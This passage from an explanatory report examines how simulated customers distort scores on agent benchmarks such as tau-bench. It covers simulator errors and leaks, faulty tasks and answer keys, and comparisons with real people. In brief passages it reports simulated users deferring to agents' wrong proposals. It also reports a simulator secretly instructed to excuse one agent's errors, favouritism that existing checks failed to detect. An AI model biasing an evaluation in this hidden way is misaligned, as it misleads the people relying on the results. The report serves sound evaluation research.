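| GLM-5.2 | Telecom | 342 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Airline | 150 | 25 | 3 | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Retail | 342 | 51 | 16 | 31% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Telecom | 342 | 13 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

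With both agents, the simulated customer caused more failures in retail than in airline or telecom. When GLM-5.2 was the agent, the customer caused 36 retail failures and the agent caused 23. Customer errors decided few airline and telecom runs, but those domains had so few failures that a small number of customer errors is a large share of them. For GLM-5.2 in telecom, the customer caused two failures in 342 runs, which was a third of all failures.

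In the retail rows, the same user model played the customer on the same tasks, but it caused 36 failures with one agent and 16 with the other. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents' writing could explain it, since vague questions or tempting alternatives give the customer more opportunities to make mistakes. The labelling could also contribute, if GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to attribute failures to the customer in conversations written in one agent's style. Either way, an error rate measured with one agent may not apply to another.

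These rates may be higher than they would be in English. Yano and colleagues suspect that their simulator follows its guidelines less closely in Japanese, and the problem seems worst in the retail tasks.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) provides figures for conversations in English. The agent was GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting, tested on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks. Real people played the customer in 483 conversations, and simulated customers did the same tasks. A language model helped assign each failure to the agent, the user or the environment. Researchers reviewed three batches of 100 labels as they refined the categories, and the last batch needed only one correction.

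With real people as customers, users caused 21% of the failures. With GPT 5.4 Mini as an ordinary simulated customer, the share differed from that by 8 percentage points, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite it differed by 12. Only the absolute differences were published, so each share could be higher or lower than 21%. It was either 13% or 29% for GPT 5.4 Mini, and either 9% or 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

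These shares can be converted back into a rate per conversation. The agent passed 61% of its runs with real people, and its pass rate with GPT 5.4 Mini differed from that by 9 points, again in an unstated direction. It therefore failed between 30% and 48% of its runs with that simulator. Combining the extremes implies that GPT 5.4 Mini caused a failure in 4% to 14% of all conversations. This range includes the 12% and 13% from 2025 as well as much lower rates, so newer user models may have improved a lot in these two domains or not at all.

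In the two studies with real people, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of failures to the person, while Kantharuban and Mueller attributed 21%. The studies used different agents, participants and versions of the tasks, and one relied on its researchers' judgement while the other used a model's help. A difference this large is a good reason not to compare shares from different studies too closely.

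### Why the share grows as agents improve

Suppose the simulated customer makes a critical error in 12% of runs and all of those runs fail. No agent can then score above 88%. As agents approach that ceiling, they make fewer mistakes, and the customer's errors cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

The model used earlier shows how quickly this happens. It assumes a fixed critical-error rate of 12% and errors that strike at random.

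| Agent's pass rate with a faultless customer | Recorded pass rate | Share of failures decided by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 11% |
| 70% | 62% | 22% |
| 84% | 74% | 39% |
| 95% | 84% | 70% |
| 100% | 88% | 100% |

The third row corresponds to GPT-4.1 in retail. The simulated customer is the same in every row, but it causes about one in ten of a weak agent's failures and about seven in ten of the failures of an agent that would pass 95% of the tasks. A developer who studies the stronger agent's failures will therefore waste most of that time.

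For the same reason, the 9% limit in telecom depends on how often the agent fails. It was low because GPT-4.1 failed two thirds of the tasks. If an agent passed 90% of its telecom runs and the simulated customer still made critical errors in 6% of all runs, those errors could explain up to 60% of the agent's failures.

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes a case close to the bottom row. A simulated user had to lead an assistant through 500 workflows, each with a series of steps and fallbacks. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time and gave it the right arguments 99.67% of the time. Yet 137 of the 500 workflows (27%) failed when the language model Qwen3 235B played the user with an ordinary prompt. The assistant can have caused very few of these failures, so the simulated user caused nearly all of them.

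Half of the labelled deviations were goal drift, in which the simulated user skipped a step, switched to a fallback too soon or attempted tasks out of order. A redesigned simulator reduced the failures to 34. The simulated user's error rate fell by three quarters, but it still caused close to 100% of the failures because the assistant continued to make almost no mistakes. A good simulator can therefore cause a high share of the failures, so improvement has to be judged by the simulator's error rate per run.

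### Have agents already passed the ceiling?

If the 2025 error rates still held, no agent could score above 87% in airline, 88% in retail or 94% in telecom. Scores from 2026 can be used to test this. Yano and colleagues ran eleven models three times per task on both the English benchmark and their Japanese version, separately from the official leaderboard.

The original software retries a run when the agent sends an empty reply or a malformed tool call, and drops the run from the average if the problem persists. This removes some of the agent's own failures from the score. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scores 98.7% in telecom under this rule and 52.0% when the dropped runs count as failures. The scores in the table below count them as failures.

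| Domain | Ceiling from 2025 error rate | Best score, all tasks | Best score, unmodified tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 87% | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Retail | 88% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Telecom | 94% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The full airline and retail sets include faulty tasks, which lower every agent's score whatever the customer does. The exact match between the best agents' scores and the ceiling on those sets is therefore misleading. The last column covers only the tasks that Yano and colleagues had no reason to change: 41 in airline, 80 in retail and all 114 in telecom.

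Agents scored above the airline ceiling on those tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95.1% of the runs, so customer errors and its own mistakes together caused less than 5% of them to fail. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B also scored above 93%. In telecom, three agents scored above 97%, and the best score implies a critical-error rate of at most 1.5%, compared with the 6% measured in 2025.

The retail result, by contrast, can't show that the simulated customer has improved. The best agent failed 10% of its runs on the unmodified tasks, and a critical-error rate just below that would fit both this score and the 2025 interval of 6% to 24%. The result also doesn't show that the customer causes the remaining failures, since the agents may find these tasks harder.

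The best of eleven scores is partly luck, and the airline figure comes from only 123 runs. Allowing for chance, the new scores would still be compatible with the low ends of the 2025 intervals, 8% for airline and 2% for telecom. Developers have also revised the tasks since the 2025 audit, and the simulated customer in the newer runs may not have been GPT-4.1. So the high scores don't prove that the audit was wrong about GPT-4.1, but they do show that its 13% and 6% can't be used to discount an airline or telecom score from 2026.

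A lower error rate doesn't make the remaining failures easier to interpret. The best telecom agent passed 98.5% of its 342 runs and failed only 5. If the simulated customer caused two of those failures, that would be 40% of them, about the same share as in retail in 2025.

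## Which apparent simulator mistakes come from faulty tasks or answer keys?

An ambiguous task or a wrong answer key can make a run fail even when the agent and the simulated customer make no mistakes. Amazon researchers estimated that these faults capped scores on the original airline tasks at about 70%, while the 13% rate of critical customer errors alone would have capped them at 87%. Some of these faults look like customer mistakes in a transcript, so anyone counting customer mistakes has to find the faulty tasks first.

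### Software, tasks and customers

Barres and colleagues name three sources of unreliability in a benchmark: implementation errors, task specification errors and user simulator errors.

Implementation errors are faults in the software around the test. One example is the rule Yano and colleagues criticized, which drops some malformed runs from the average. Another comes from *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run by Princeton researchers. In December 2025 they removed one agent setup's results because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Both faults can raise scores, and neither involves the simulated customer.

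A task specification error is a fault in the written task, such as an instruction that omits a detail the grader depends on or an answer key that breaks the company's policy. A user simulator error occurs when the simulator departs from an instruction that was clear enough to follow.

Before auditing the simulated customer, Barres and colleagues tried to remove the other two kinds of error. They gave the tools in every domain the same format and built a small mock domain for testing the software in isolation. They also divided each task instruction into separate fields, including what the customer knows and doesn't know. Reviewers then ran a simulation of each task and could correct the agent's or simulator's mistakes partway through so that the conversation reached the end. This let them check the whole task for missing details, excessive detail and multiple valid solutions.

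Benchmarks without a simulated user also have faulty tasks and answer keys. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes coding tasks that have several valid interpretations but whose tests accept only one.

### How a vague instruction makes a faithful customer look erratic

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the Amazon study behind the 70% estimate, gives an example of a vague τ-bench instruction. A customer is supposed to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one of them. If the agent lists both and asks which to use, the user simulator has to pick one, even though it can't see the database and its instruction favours neither card. If it picks at random, about half the runs fail.

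Neither choice of card contradicts the instruction, but someone who compared two of these transcripts might think the customer was unreliable because it chose a different card each time.

Cancellation reasons cause the same problem. The simulator may have to choose between the two reasons the policy allows, as in Ivan Hernandez's task, and the order record can store the choice. In two other retail tasks, the original answer keys each accepted only one reason. Cuadron and colleagues changed both keys to accept either.

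The fault is in the task, because no answer to the payment question reliably leads to the correct end state. A strict annotator could still blame the simulator for choosing a card, since the simulator's guidelines require it to treat anything missing from the instruction as unknown. But a customer who answers "I don't know" when asked how to pay can't complete a purchase.

Underspecified instructions make some audits of the simulated customer hard to interpret. *AURA* (2025) manually checked 50 airline conversations and found that GPT-4o, playing the customer, departed from its instruction in 11. One of the four error patterns was misinterpretation, which is the simulator's fault only if the instruction had one clear meaning. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions underspecified, so some of the 11 departures may be task faults.

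### The first review of failed runs

When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, they reviewed 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o. They traced 4 to typos or ambiguities in the task instruction, 36 to the agent, and none to the model playing the customer.

The 4 task faults make up 10% of the 40 failures, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 23%. The absence of customer errors is harder to accept, because Seshadri and colleagues, also using GPT-4o as the agent, later attributed 40% of failed retail runs to the simulated customer. If the true share were near 40%, a sample of 40 failures would almost always include some customer errors.

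The two teams probably used different standards. Yao and colleagues counted the Mei Kovacs run as an agent failure, even though the customer approved a lamp that didn't match what the customer had asked for, so the 36 agent failures could include others that a more careful customer would have prevented.

### Wrong answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and released a corrected set called τ-Bench Verified. They list corrections to the answer keys of 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks. They also found 31 airline instructions and 53 retail instructions underspecified.

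In one airline task, the customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation. The original answer key included a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. In one retail task, the customer wanted to exchange an item for the cheapest version, but the answer key required an exchange for the identical item, which the policy forbids.

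Some corrections don't affect the result. The grader compares end states, so it doesn't matter whether an agent cancels order A or order B first. At least seven of the 18 retail corrections only allow a different order of independent actions or change steps that read data or do arithmetic. That leaves at most 11 tasks, or about 10% of the domain, where the correction could change the result. This is close to the estimate by Cuadron and colleagues that faulty answer keys capped retail scores at around 92%.

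In the airline domain, their cap of roughly 70% means there are about 15 tasks that a correct agent can't pass. So it must be able to pass the other nine or so tasks with corrected keys at least some of the time.

Some corrections are open to dispute. In one airline task, the customer claims that someone approved a cancellation by phone. Under the original key, the booking stays in place, but under the corrected key, the agent looks up the reservation and then cancels it. Other corrections in the same list require the agent to confirm eligibility before cancelling, so another auditor might well prefer the original. A corrected retail key lets the agent change an order's items and then its address, although the policy forbids further changes once the items have been modified.

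Princeton researchers removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Their *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks. They excluded the other 24 for reasons that include:

- answer keys with incorrect values, such as the wrong passenger details
- answer keys that contradict the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy forbids cancelling
- ambiguous or underspecified descriptions
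- dates in the past, which make the requested action impossible

The exclusions probably don't independently confirm the Amazon audit, because the leaderboard cites *SABER* and the number of excluded tasks matches the number of airline answer keys that Cuadron and colleagues corrected.

### How the scores moved

Cuadron and colleagues tested three agents on the original and corrected tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer in every run. The table shows the agents' scores, averaged over three runs, without the safeguards that the paper proposes.

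| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

Correcting the faulty tasks moved GPT-5 from last place to first in the airline domain. The original scores were so close that their order could have been chance, but on the corrected tasks GPT-5 led Qwen3 by 20 points.

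Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys and also added missing details to the instructions, which left the simulated customer with less to improvise. They made both changes at once, so their comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the gains.

The Princeton leaderboards show a similar rise. Thirteen agents scored between 21.3% and 58.8% on all 50 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and between 32.1% and 83.1% on the 26 clean tasks. If both leaderboards cover the same agents and runs, the average pass rate was 62% on the clean tasks and about 25% on the excluded ones. Agents can pass a faulty task if the customer happens to choose the accepted option, or if the agent makes the same mistake that is in the answer key.

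Scores on τ²-bench suggest that its airline tasks still had many faults after Barres and colleagues revised them. Inspect Evals reported that GPT-5, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer, passed 58% of its runs in airline, 82.5% in retail and 93.9% in telecom. GPT-5 outscored the GPT-4.1 agent by nearly 60 points in telecom but by only 2 points in airline. The airline score comes from one run per task, but GPT-5 also scored only 62.5% in airline on the official leaderboard, which uses four runs per task. Customer errors alone are unlikely to explain a score so far below 87%.

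A faulty grading method can also inflate scores. Zhu and colleagues (2025) audited agent benchmarks against a checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the correct result in those tasks is an unchanged database. Half of the 26 entries on the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard score below 38%.

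### The repairs in τ³-bench

The task corrections in τ³-bench removed incorrect expected actions, resolved ambiguities and tightened the grading criteria across airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra particularly credited Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified for these corrections and also mentioned contributions from Anthropic.

EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, a guide to running the benchmark, counts more than 75 fixes in total but lists the domains as airline, retail and banking. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* adds that some fixes removed impossible constraints or supplied missing fallback behaviours. Without a fallback, the simulator has to improvise when the customer's first choice is unavailable, and the result can easily look like a simulator error.

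Sierra's announcement gives no scores from before and after the fixes, so their effect on agents' results is unclear. Sierra may also have missed some faults. Yano and colleagues made their own repairs to airline and retail tasks, also in 2026, though some of these may overlap with Sierra's.

### How to tell a faulty task from a faulty customer

A benchmark developer can start by replaying the answer key's actions without a simulated customer. Barres and colleagues automated this for telecom tasks, which combine functions that create a problem, functions that solve it and checks on the final state. For example, one function turns on airplane mode, another turns it off, and a check confirms that the phone has service. The software runs the solution and confirms that every check passes and that the problem remains until the last step. This rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing only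 part of the work.

Replaying the answer key is a weaker test in retail and airline because the expected database comes from carrying out the same actions. The result will match even if those actions break the policy. A replay can catch actions that the tools reject, but a person still has to compare the key with the policy and the instruction.

The next step is to let an agent attempt the task without a customer. In their "No-User" mode, Barres and colleagues gave the agent a written summary of the problem and control of all the tools, including the customer's. If an agent passes this way, the task is solvable. But passing doesn't show that the customer's instruction is clear, because the summary may contain details that the instruction lacks.

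If an agent fails a task only when the simulated customer is present, the simulator isn't necessarily at fault. In telecom, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower with a customer than without one, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. The simulated customer made critical errors in only 6% of these conversations, so much of the drop probably came from the difficulty of guiding someone else through a repair.

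The developer can then run the full task several times with different agents and user models, and read the failed conversations.

| Pattern of failures | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Every agent fails with every user model | Task or answer key |
| The result depends on a choice the instruction leaves open | Task instruction |
| Runs fail only when the customer contradicts its instruction | User simulator |
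| One agent fails with every user model, while the others pass | Agent |

Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, offers some support for the first row. Its developers repaired 28 tasks, including several that no agent had solved. After the repairs, agents solved those tasks in some runs, and no task in the benchmark remained unsolved.

A task that every agent fails may also just be hard. The best agent failed most of the banking tasks even when it had exactly the documents it needed. To tell a hard task from a faulty one, someone has to work out the correct solution from the policy and compare it with the answer key.

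Different user models can also share a weakness, such as a tendency to agree with the agent. If they all accept a refund that the customer should refuse, every agent may fail a sound task. The transcripts would show the customer contradicting its instruction, but someone who saw only the scores would suspect the task.

An ambiguity in a task can go unnoticed if the task is run only a few times. If the simulator chooses between two credit cards at random, four runs will all end the same way one time in eight. The task would look sound if all four passed, and the answer key would look wrong if all four failed.

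The hardest cases to classify involve instructions that are clear but long. Suppose an instruction gives the customer six conditions and the simulator regularly omits the last one. This is a simulator error, because the instruction was unambiguous, but the developer might prevent it by shortening the text or moving that condition to the beginning. Fewer failures after such a rewrite would show that the wording contributed, but not that the original instruction was wrong.

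## Do simulator mistakes scatter scores or push them in one direction?

Simulator mistakes do both. They spoil runs at random, so an agent's score varies from one test to the next. They also shift the average score: critical errors lower it by turning passes into failures, and leaks raise it by turning failures into passes. Strong agents probably score lower than they would with a faultless customer, but most user models give agents higher scores than they would get with real people. These shifts don't change the ranking of agents if the simulated customer treats every agent alike, but there are signs that it doesn't.

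### Random scatter and systematic bias

Random scatter is the variation between repeated measurements of the same thing. If an agent passes 84% of retail runs in the long term, its score from a single attempt at each of the 115 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, so 81% or 87% would be unsurprising. Averaging over more runs reduces the scatter.

Systematic bias is the difference between the long-term average score and the value the test should measure, and adding runs doesn't reduce it. If the simulated customer spoils 12% of an agent's runs, a thousand runs will only give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

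The same score can be too low as a measure of the agent's success with customers who follow the task instruction exactly, and too high as a measure of its success with real people, who, like simulators, forget conditions and misread questions.

### A simple model of the bias

Adding leaks to the earlier model of critical errors gives a rough picture of the bias. Let p be the agent's success with a faultless customer, e the critical-error rate, and l the chance that a leak rescues a run the agent would otherwise have failed. Then:

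observed success = (1 − e)(p + (1 − p)l)

The second bracket adds together the runs the agent passes unaided and the runs it passes only because of a leak. As before, every run with a critical error fails.

The table uses e = 0.12, the rate from the 2025 retail audit, and l = 0.10, which is only an illustration.

| Success with a faultless customer | Observed success | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | −11 points |
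| 60% | 56% | −4 points |
| 42% | 42% | None |
| 20% | 25% | +5 points |

Critical errors turn passes into failures, so they lower a strong agent's score more because it passes more often, while leaks turn failures into passes and so raise a weak agent's score more. The two effects cancel for an agent that passes about 42% of runs. The same simulated customer therefore raises the scores of agents below that level and lowers the scores of agents above it.

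The scores also move closer together. The agents with true success rates of 95% and 60% are 35 points apart, but their benchmark scores differ by only 28. In this model, every gap shrinks by the same factor, (1 − e)(1 − l), which is 0.79 here. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from scatter, so a researcher would need about twice as many runs to separate these two agents as confidently as with a simulated customer that made no mistakes.

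### Errors that differ between agents

The model assumes that e and l are the same for every agent. If they are, a better agent always gets a higher expected score, so the ranking is correct even though every score may be wrong.

Suppose instead that agent A passes 90% of runs when the simulated customer makes no errors and agent B passes 85%, but A writes long, leading messages that cause the customer to make more errors. If the customer makes critical errors in 15% of A's runs and 5% of B's, and l is still 0.10, A scores 77% and B scores 82%, so the better agent ranks second.

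Differences of roughly this size occur in practice. In the Japanese retail runs by Yano and colleagues, the simulated customer caused failures in 11% of GLM-5.2's runs but only 5% of Qwen3.5-397B's. Qwen3.5-397B scored higher, 85% to 82%, but excluding those failures reverses the ranking and puts GLM-5.2 ahead, 91% to 89%. A two-point lead could be chance, and the agents may have caused some of the customer's errors with confusing replies.

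Leaks can also reverse a ranking, because they help only with certain weaknesses. For example, one agent might pass 80% of runs and fail the rest through bad arithmetic, which no leak can fix. A second agent might pass 75% and often fail because it forgets to ask questions, so leaks turn 40% of its failures into passes. With e at 0.12 for both, the first agent scores 70% and the second scores 75%.

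### How much the choice of user model matters

To test the effect of the user model, Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent, changed only the model playing the customer, and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each customer model.

| User model | Agent's success | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
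| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The same agent scored 9 points higher when Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is the largest of six possible comparisons and rests on three runs per model. The differences among the other three user models are small enough that they could be due to chance.

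A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the new customer is better. In the model above, cutting critical errors from 12% to zero would raise a score of 67% to 76%, almost exactly the observed change. More leaks could produce the same rise, but if critical errors stayed at 12%, leaks would have to turn about 40% of the agent's failures into passes. Fewer critical errors are the more plausible explanation, because Jain and Sandhu found that leaks had little effect on the pass rate, though they tested a more capable agent. Seshadri and colleagues also raise the possibility that Sonnet 4.5 had seen the benchmark's tasks during training.

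The wording of the simulator's prompt also seems to matter. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite phrases only once or twice in a conversation, the agent's success rate on 18 retail tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. They ran each task only five times under each prompt, so many tasks would have moved by chance even with the same prompt.

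*AppWorld-UL*, whose 516 tasks involve apps such as email and shopping, found a smaller spread. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate was 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user, 44.5% with GPT-5 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5. *AppWorld-UL* calls this variation minimal because the standard deviation is 2.2 points. However, the range is 5.3 points, and the four scores from Seshadri and colleagues have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so the two benchmarks differ less than they first appear to.

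Some of the spread in *AppWorld-UL*'s scores may be random, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points if it comes from one attempt at every task. But the test compared only three user models, all made by OpenAI, and models from different companies might vary more.

Simulator mistakes probably have a smaller effect in *AppWorld-UL*, where the simulated user answers from a short list of prepared questions and answers and deflects anything else. This user doesn't open the conversation or decide when the task is finished, so it has fewer ways to affect the result than a τ-bench customer.

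Another experiment in *AppWorld-UL* gives an idea of how much a severe leak could raise scores. When the researchers put everything the user knew into the agent's prompt, GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks, compared with 41.8% when it had to ask. The lower figure counts only tasks where the agent also asked every necessary question, but this made little difference because successful agents nearly always had. These tasks were built around missing information, so the effect in customer service should be smaller. A user model that recites its whole instruction could still add far more than the few points that separate leading agents.

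### Simulated customers compared with real people

Seshadri and colleagues also replaced the simulated customer with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited nine groups, eight of about 40 people and one of 22. The six American groups combined three age ranges with two dialects, Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Each participant received written instructions for four retail tasks and messaged the same GPT-4o agent. The researchers had removed names and personality cues from the instructions for both people and simulators.

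The 18 tasks were split evenly across six difficulty levels, defined by how many times out of five (zero to five) GPT-4o had passed each task when it played both agent and customer. Its average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design.

With American participants the agent passed 45.2% of runs, so the simulated average was about 5 points too high. The differences at individual levels of difficulty were much larger. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed with one three times out of five. The simulator understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on some moderately hard ones, and these opposite errors partly cancelled in the average.

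Seshadri and colleagues measure the mismatch with a calibration error, which is the average absolute difference between human and simulated success across the six levels, weighted by the number of human conversations at each level. This error was 15.1 points for American participants. Among speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost identical to the simulated average, but the calibration error was still 11.7 points.

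The underestimate on the hardest tasks comes partly from how the researchers selected them. A task that the agent passes 31% of the time will produce five failures in a row about one time in six, and the researchers would then put it in the 0% group. New runs with the same simulator would probably also have given this group a higher score. The success rate with human users can't fall below zero either, so any difference in this group has to be an underestimate.

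This objection doesn't apply to the moderately hard tasks. GPT-4o passed about 68% of all retail runs, so if luck had affected which tasks scored 60%, their true success rate would probably be above 60%. The human result of 39% is well below that. But it comes from only three tasks, and one badly worded instruction could account for much of the gap.

The size of the bias also varied between groups of users. The agent passed 39.4% of runs with speakers of African American Vernacular English, 11 percentage points lower than with speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Calibration error was also higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success was between 43% and 47% in India, Kenya and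 Nigeria, and 49.2% for speakers of Standard American English in the United States, but the differences between countries were not statistically significant. A single simulated score therefore can't predict success accurately for all of these groups.

People and simulators also produced different kinds of failure. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people, matched for difficulty, to compare them with the 45 simulated failures described earlier.

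| Source of the failure | Simulated customer | Real person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| Customer | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

The agent was solely responsible for about half of the failures with simulated customers and a quarter of those with real customers. A developer who studied only simulated conversations would see many wrong tool calls and missing answers, and too few of the misunderstandings that are common with real customers.

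### The easy customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a clearer upward bias. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 original retail and airline tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 user models play the customer in the same tasks.

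GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of its runs with people. It scored higher with most general-purpose user models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation all gave scores below the human figure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so they probably result from more frequent critical errors rather than greater realism.

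One explanation for the higher scores is that simulated customers reveal information early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, while people put 32%. In one retail task, a person who wants to return an air purifier is asked for their name, postcode and order number, and replies "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gives the name and postcode in full sentences and adds that it doesn't remember the order number. The task takes three turns with GPT-4o and eight with the person.

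Simulated customers also push back less than people do. In one airline conversation, a person sees that the agent has the wrong booking, refuses the proposed change and twice types "Wrong reservation". In the same task, GPT-4o apologizes and asks the agent to go ahead and add three bags to a booking the agent has just described as a different trip. Across all its conversations, GPT-4o changed its approach or offered an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured this by searching every message for phrases such as "instead" and "let's try", so the figures include messages that had nothing to do with an agent's mistake.

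The two habits may affect the score differently. Early information usually makes the agent's work easier. When the customer doesn't push back, the agent avoids an argument, but a wrong proposal can also get through, as when Mei Kovacs accepted a lamp no dimmer than her old one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe the simulated customer as an "easy mode" for agents. The scores fit that description, but the study did not test how much each habit affected them.

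Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how much an agent's results differ between groups of people, a baseline that Seshadri and colleagues lacked. On a similar calibration measure, their three human groups differed from each other by an average of 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the simulated customer, differed from people by the same 8.1 points, GPT-4o by 9.6, GPT-5.1 by 17.2 and GPT-3.5-turbo by 33.9. Some user models therefore reproduced the human success rates about as well as another group of people did, while others were much less accurate.

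### Why both biases can be real

The human studies are compatible with the model, in which critical errors make a good agent's score too low. The model compares the simulator with a faultless customer, whereas the studies compare it with real people. People make critical errors too, so an agent can score even lower with them than with the simulator.

Suppose an agent would pass 80% of runs with a faultless customer. If human customers make critical errors in 20% of runs and leak nothing useful, the agent passes 64%. If a simulated customer makes critical errors in 5% of runs and its leaks turn 10% of the agent's failures into passes, the agent passes 78%. These invented rates reproduce the score with human customers and the highest score with simulated customers from Zhou, Sun and colleagues. Other rates would fit equally well, including some with many more simulator errors and much more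 leaking.

The human score is the relevant standard for a company that wants to predict how an agent will perform with its customers. It is less suited to measuring the agent's ability alone, because paid participants are playing a role and have no real order to lose. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to limit careless role-play by screening the conversations with GPT-5. In a check of 51 conversations, a researcher agreed with 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 had accepted. The screening should have removed most of the worst conversations, but participants can still forget a condition even when they make an honest effort.

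The grader also contributes to the difference. Participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failures. Some of them had probably accepted a reasonable outcome that differed from the answer key, and others may have been graded against one of the faulty keys in the original tasks. Participants also considered a third of the recorded passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. The 14-point gap in the benchmark's score therefore doesn't measure the difference in how often customers got what they wanted.

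### Do the rankings survive?

A biased benchmark could still be useful if it ranked agents correctly. Neither human study can show whether this happens in customer service, because people talked to only one agent in each. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also ran five of their user models with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they were testing whether the ranking of the user models stayed the same.

Results with the second agent hint that user models treat agents unequally. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.2 as the agent, the calibration error fell from 34 points to about 11 with GPT-3.5-turbo as the customer, but changed by less than 3 points with each of the other four user models. The errors with Gemini aren't proper measures of realism, because the human results in both cases came from conversations with GPT-5.2. Still, the large change for only one user model suggests that GPT-3.5-turbo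 handled the two agents very differently.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested rankings most directly in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took 351 real sessions in which people had used agents to make things such as web apps, games and design assets, and replayed them with six simulated users and nine agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each user reaction. An agent gained points when the user accepted its work or stopped, and lost points when the user corrected or rejected it. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

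Kendall's τ measures agreement between the two rankings as the share of agent pairs in the same order in both minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The best simulator, from the earlier SimulatorArena project, reached 0.67. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so it put 30 in the right order and 6 in the wrong one. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, with 26 pairs right and 10 wrong. A random ordering would do at least as well as the Sonnet 5 simulator about 6% of the time. With only nine agents, the difference between the two simulators could also be chance.

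These results suggest that simulators partly preserve agent rankings. A simulator that orders five pairs out of six correctly will usually separate a strong agent from a weak one, but it can't be trusted to order agents ranked next to each other. Even this may overstate the simulator's accuracy, since the same model labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, and any quirks in its labelling would make the two rankings more alike.

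One pair of conversations shows how a simulated user can hide a difference between agents. The user asked for a complete package for a video channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both as image files, while the other delivered only text prompts for making them with another tool. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In τ-bench, such praise would affect the score only if it led the agent to make a wrong change or ended the conversation early.

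Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also deliberately made the simulated user favour a chosen agent by telling it to excuse that agent's errors. Agreement with the reference ranking fell by 0.04, a small but statistically reliable drop. Three existing sets of tests for user simulators failed to detect the favouritism. The tests measure qualities such as natural writing and consistency with the user's goal, and a simulated user can have both while judging one agent more kindly than another.

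### Does a more human-like customer give better rankings?

Choosing the user model that behaves most like a person does not reliably produce correct rankings of agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues scored each simulator on how closely it resembled real users as a group and, separately, on how well it ranked agents. The ranking score combines Kendall's τ with the size of the gaps between agents.

| Simulator | Resemblance to real users | Agreement on agents |
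|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with user profiles | 87 | 47 |
| τ²-bench method with GPT-4.1 | 82 | 33 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a trained user simulator | 82 | 27 |
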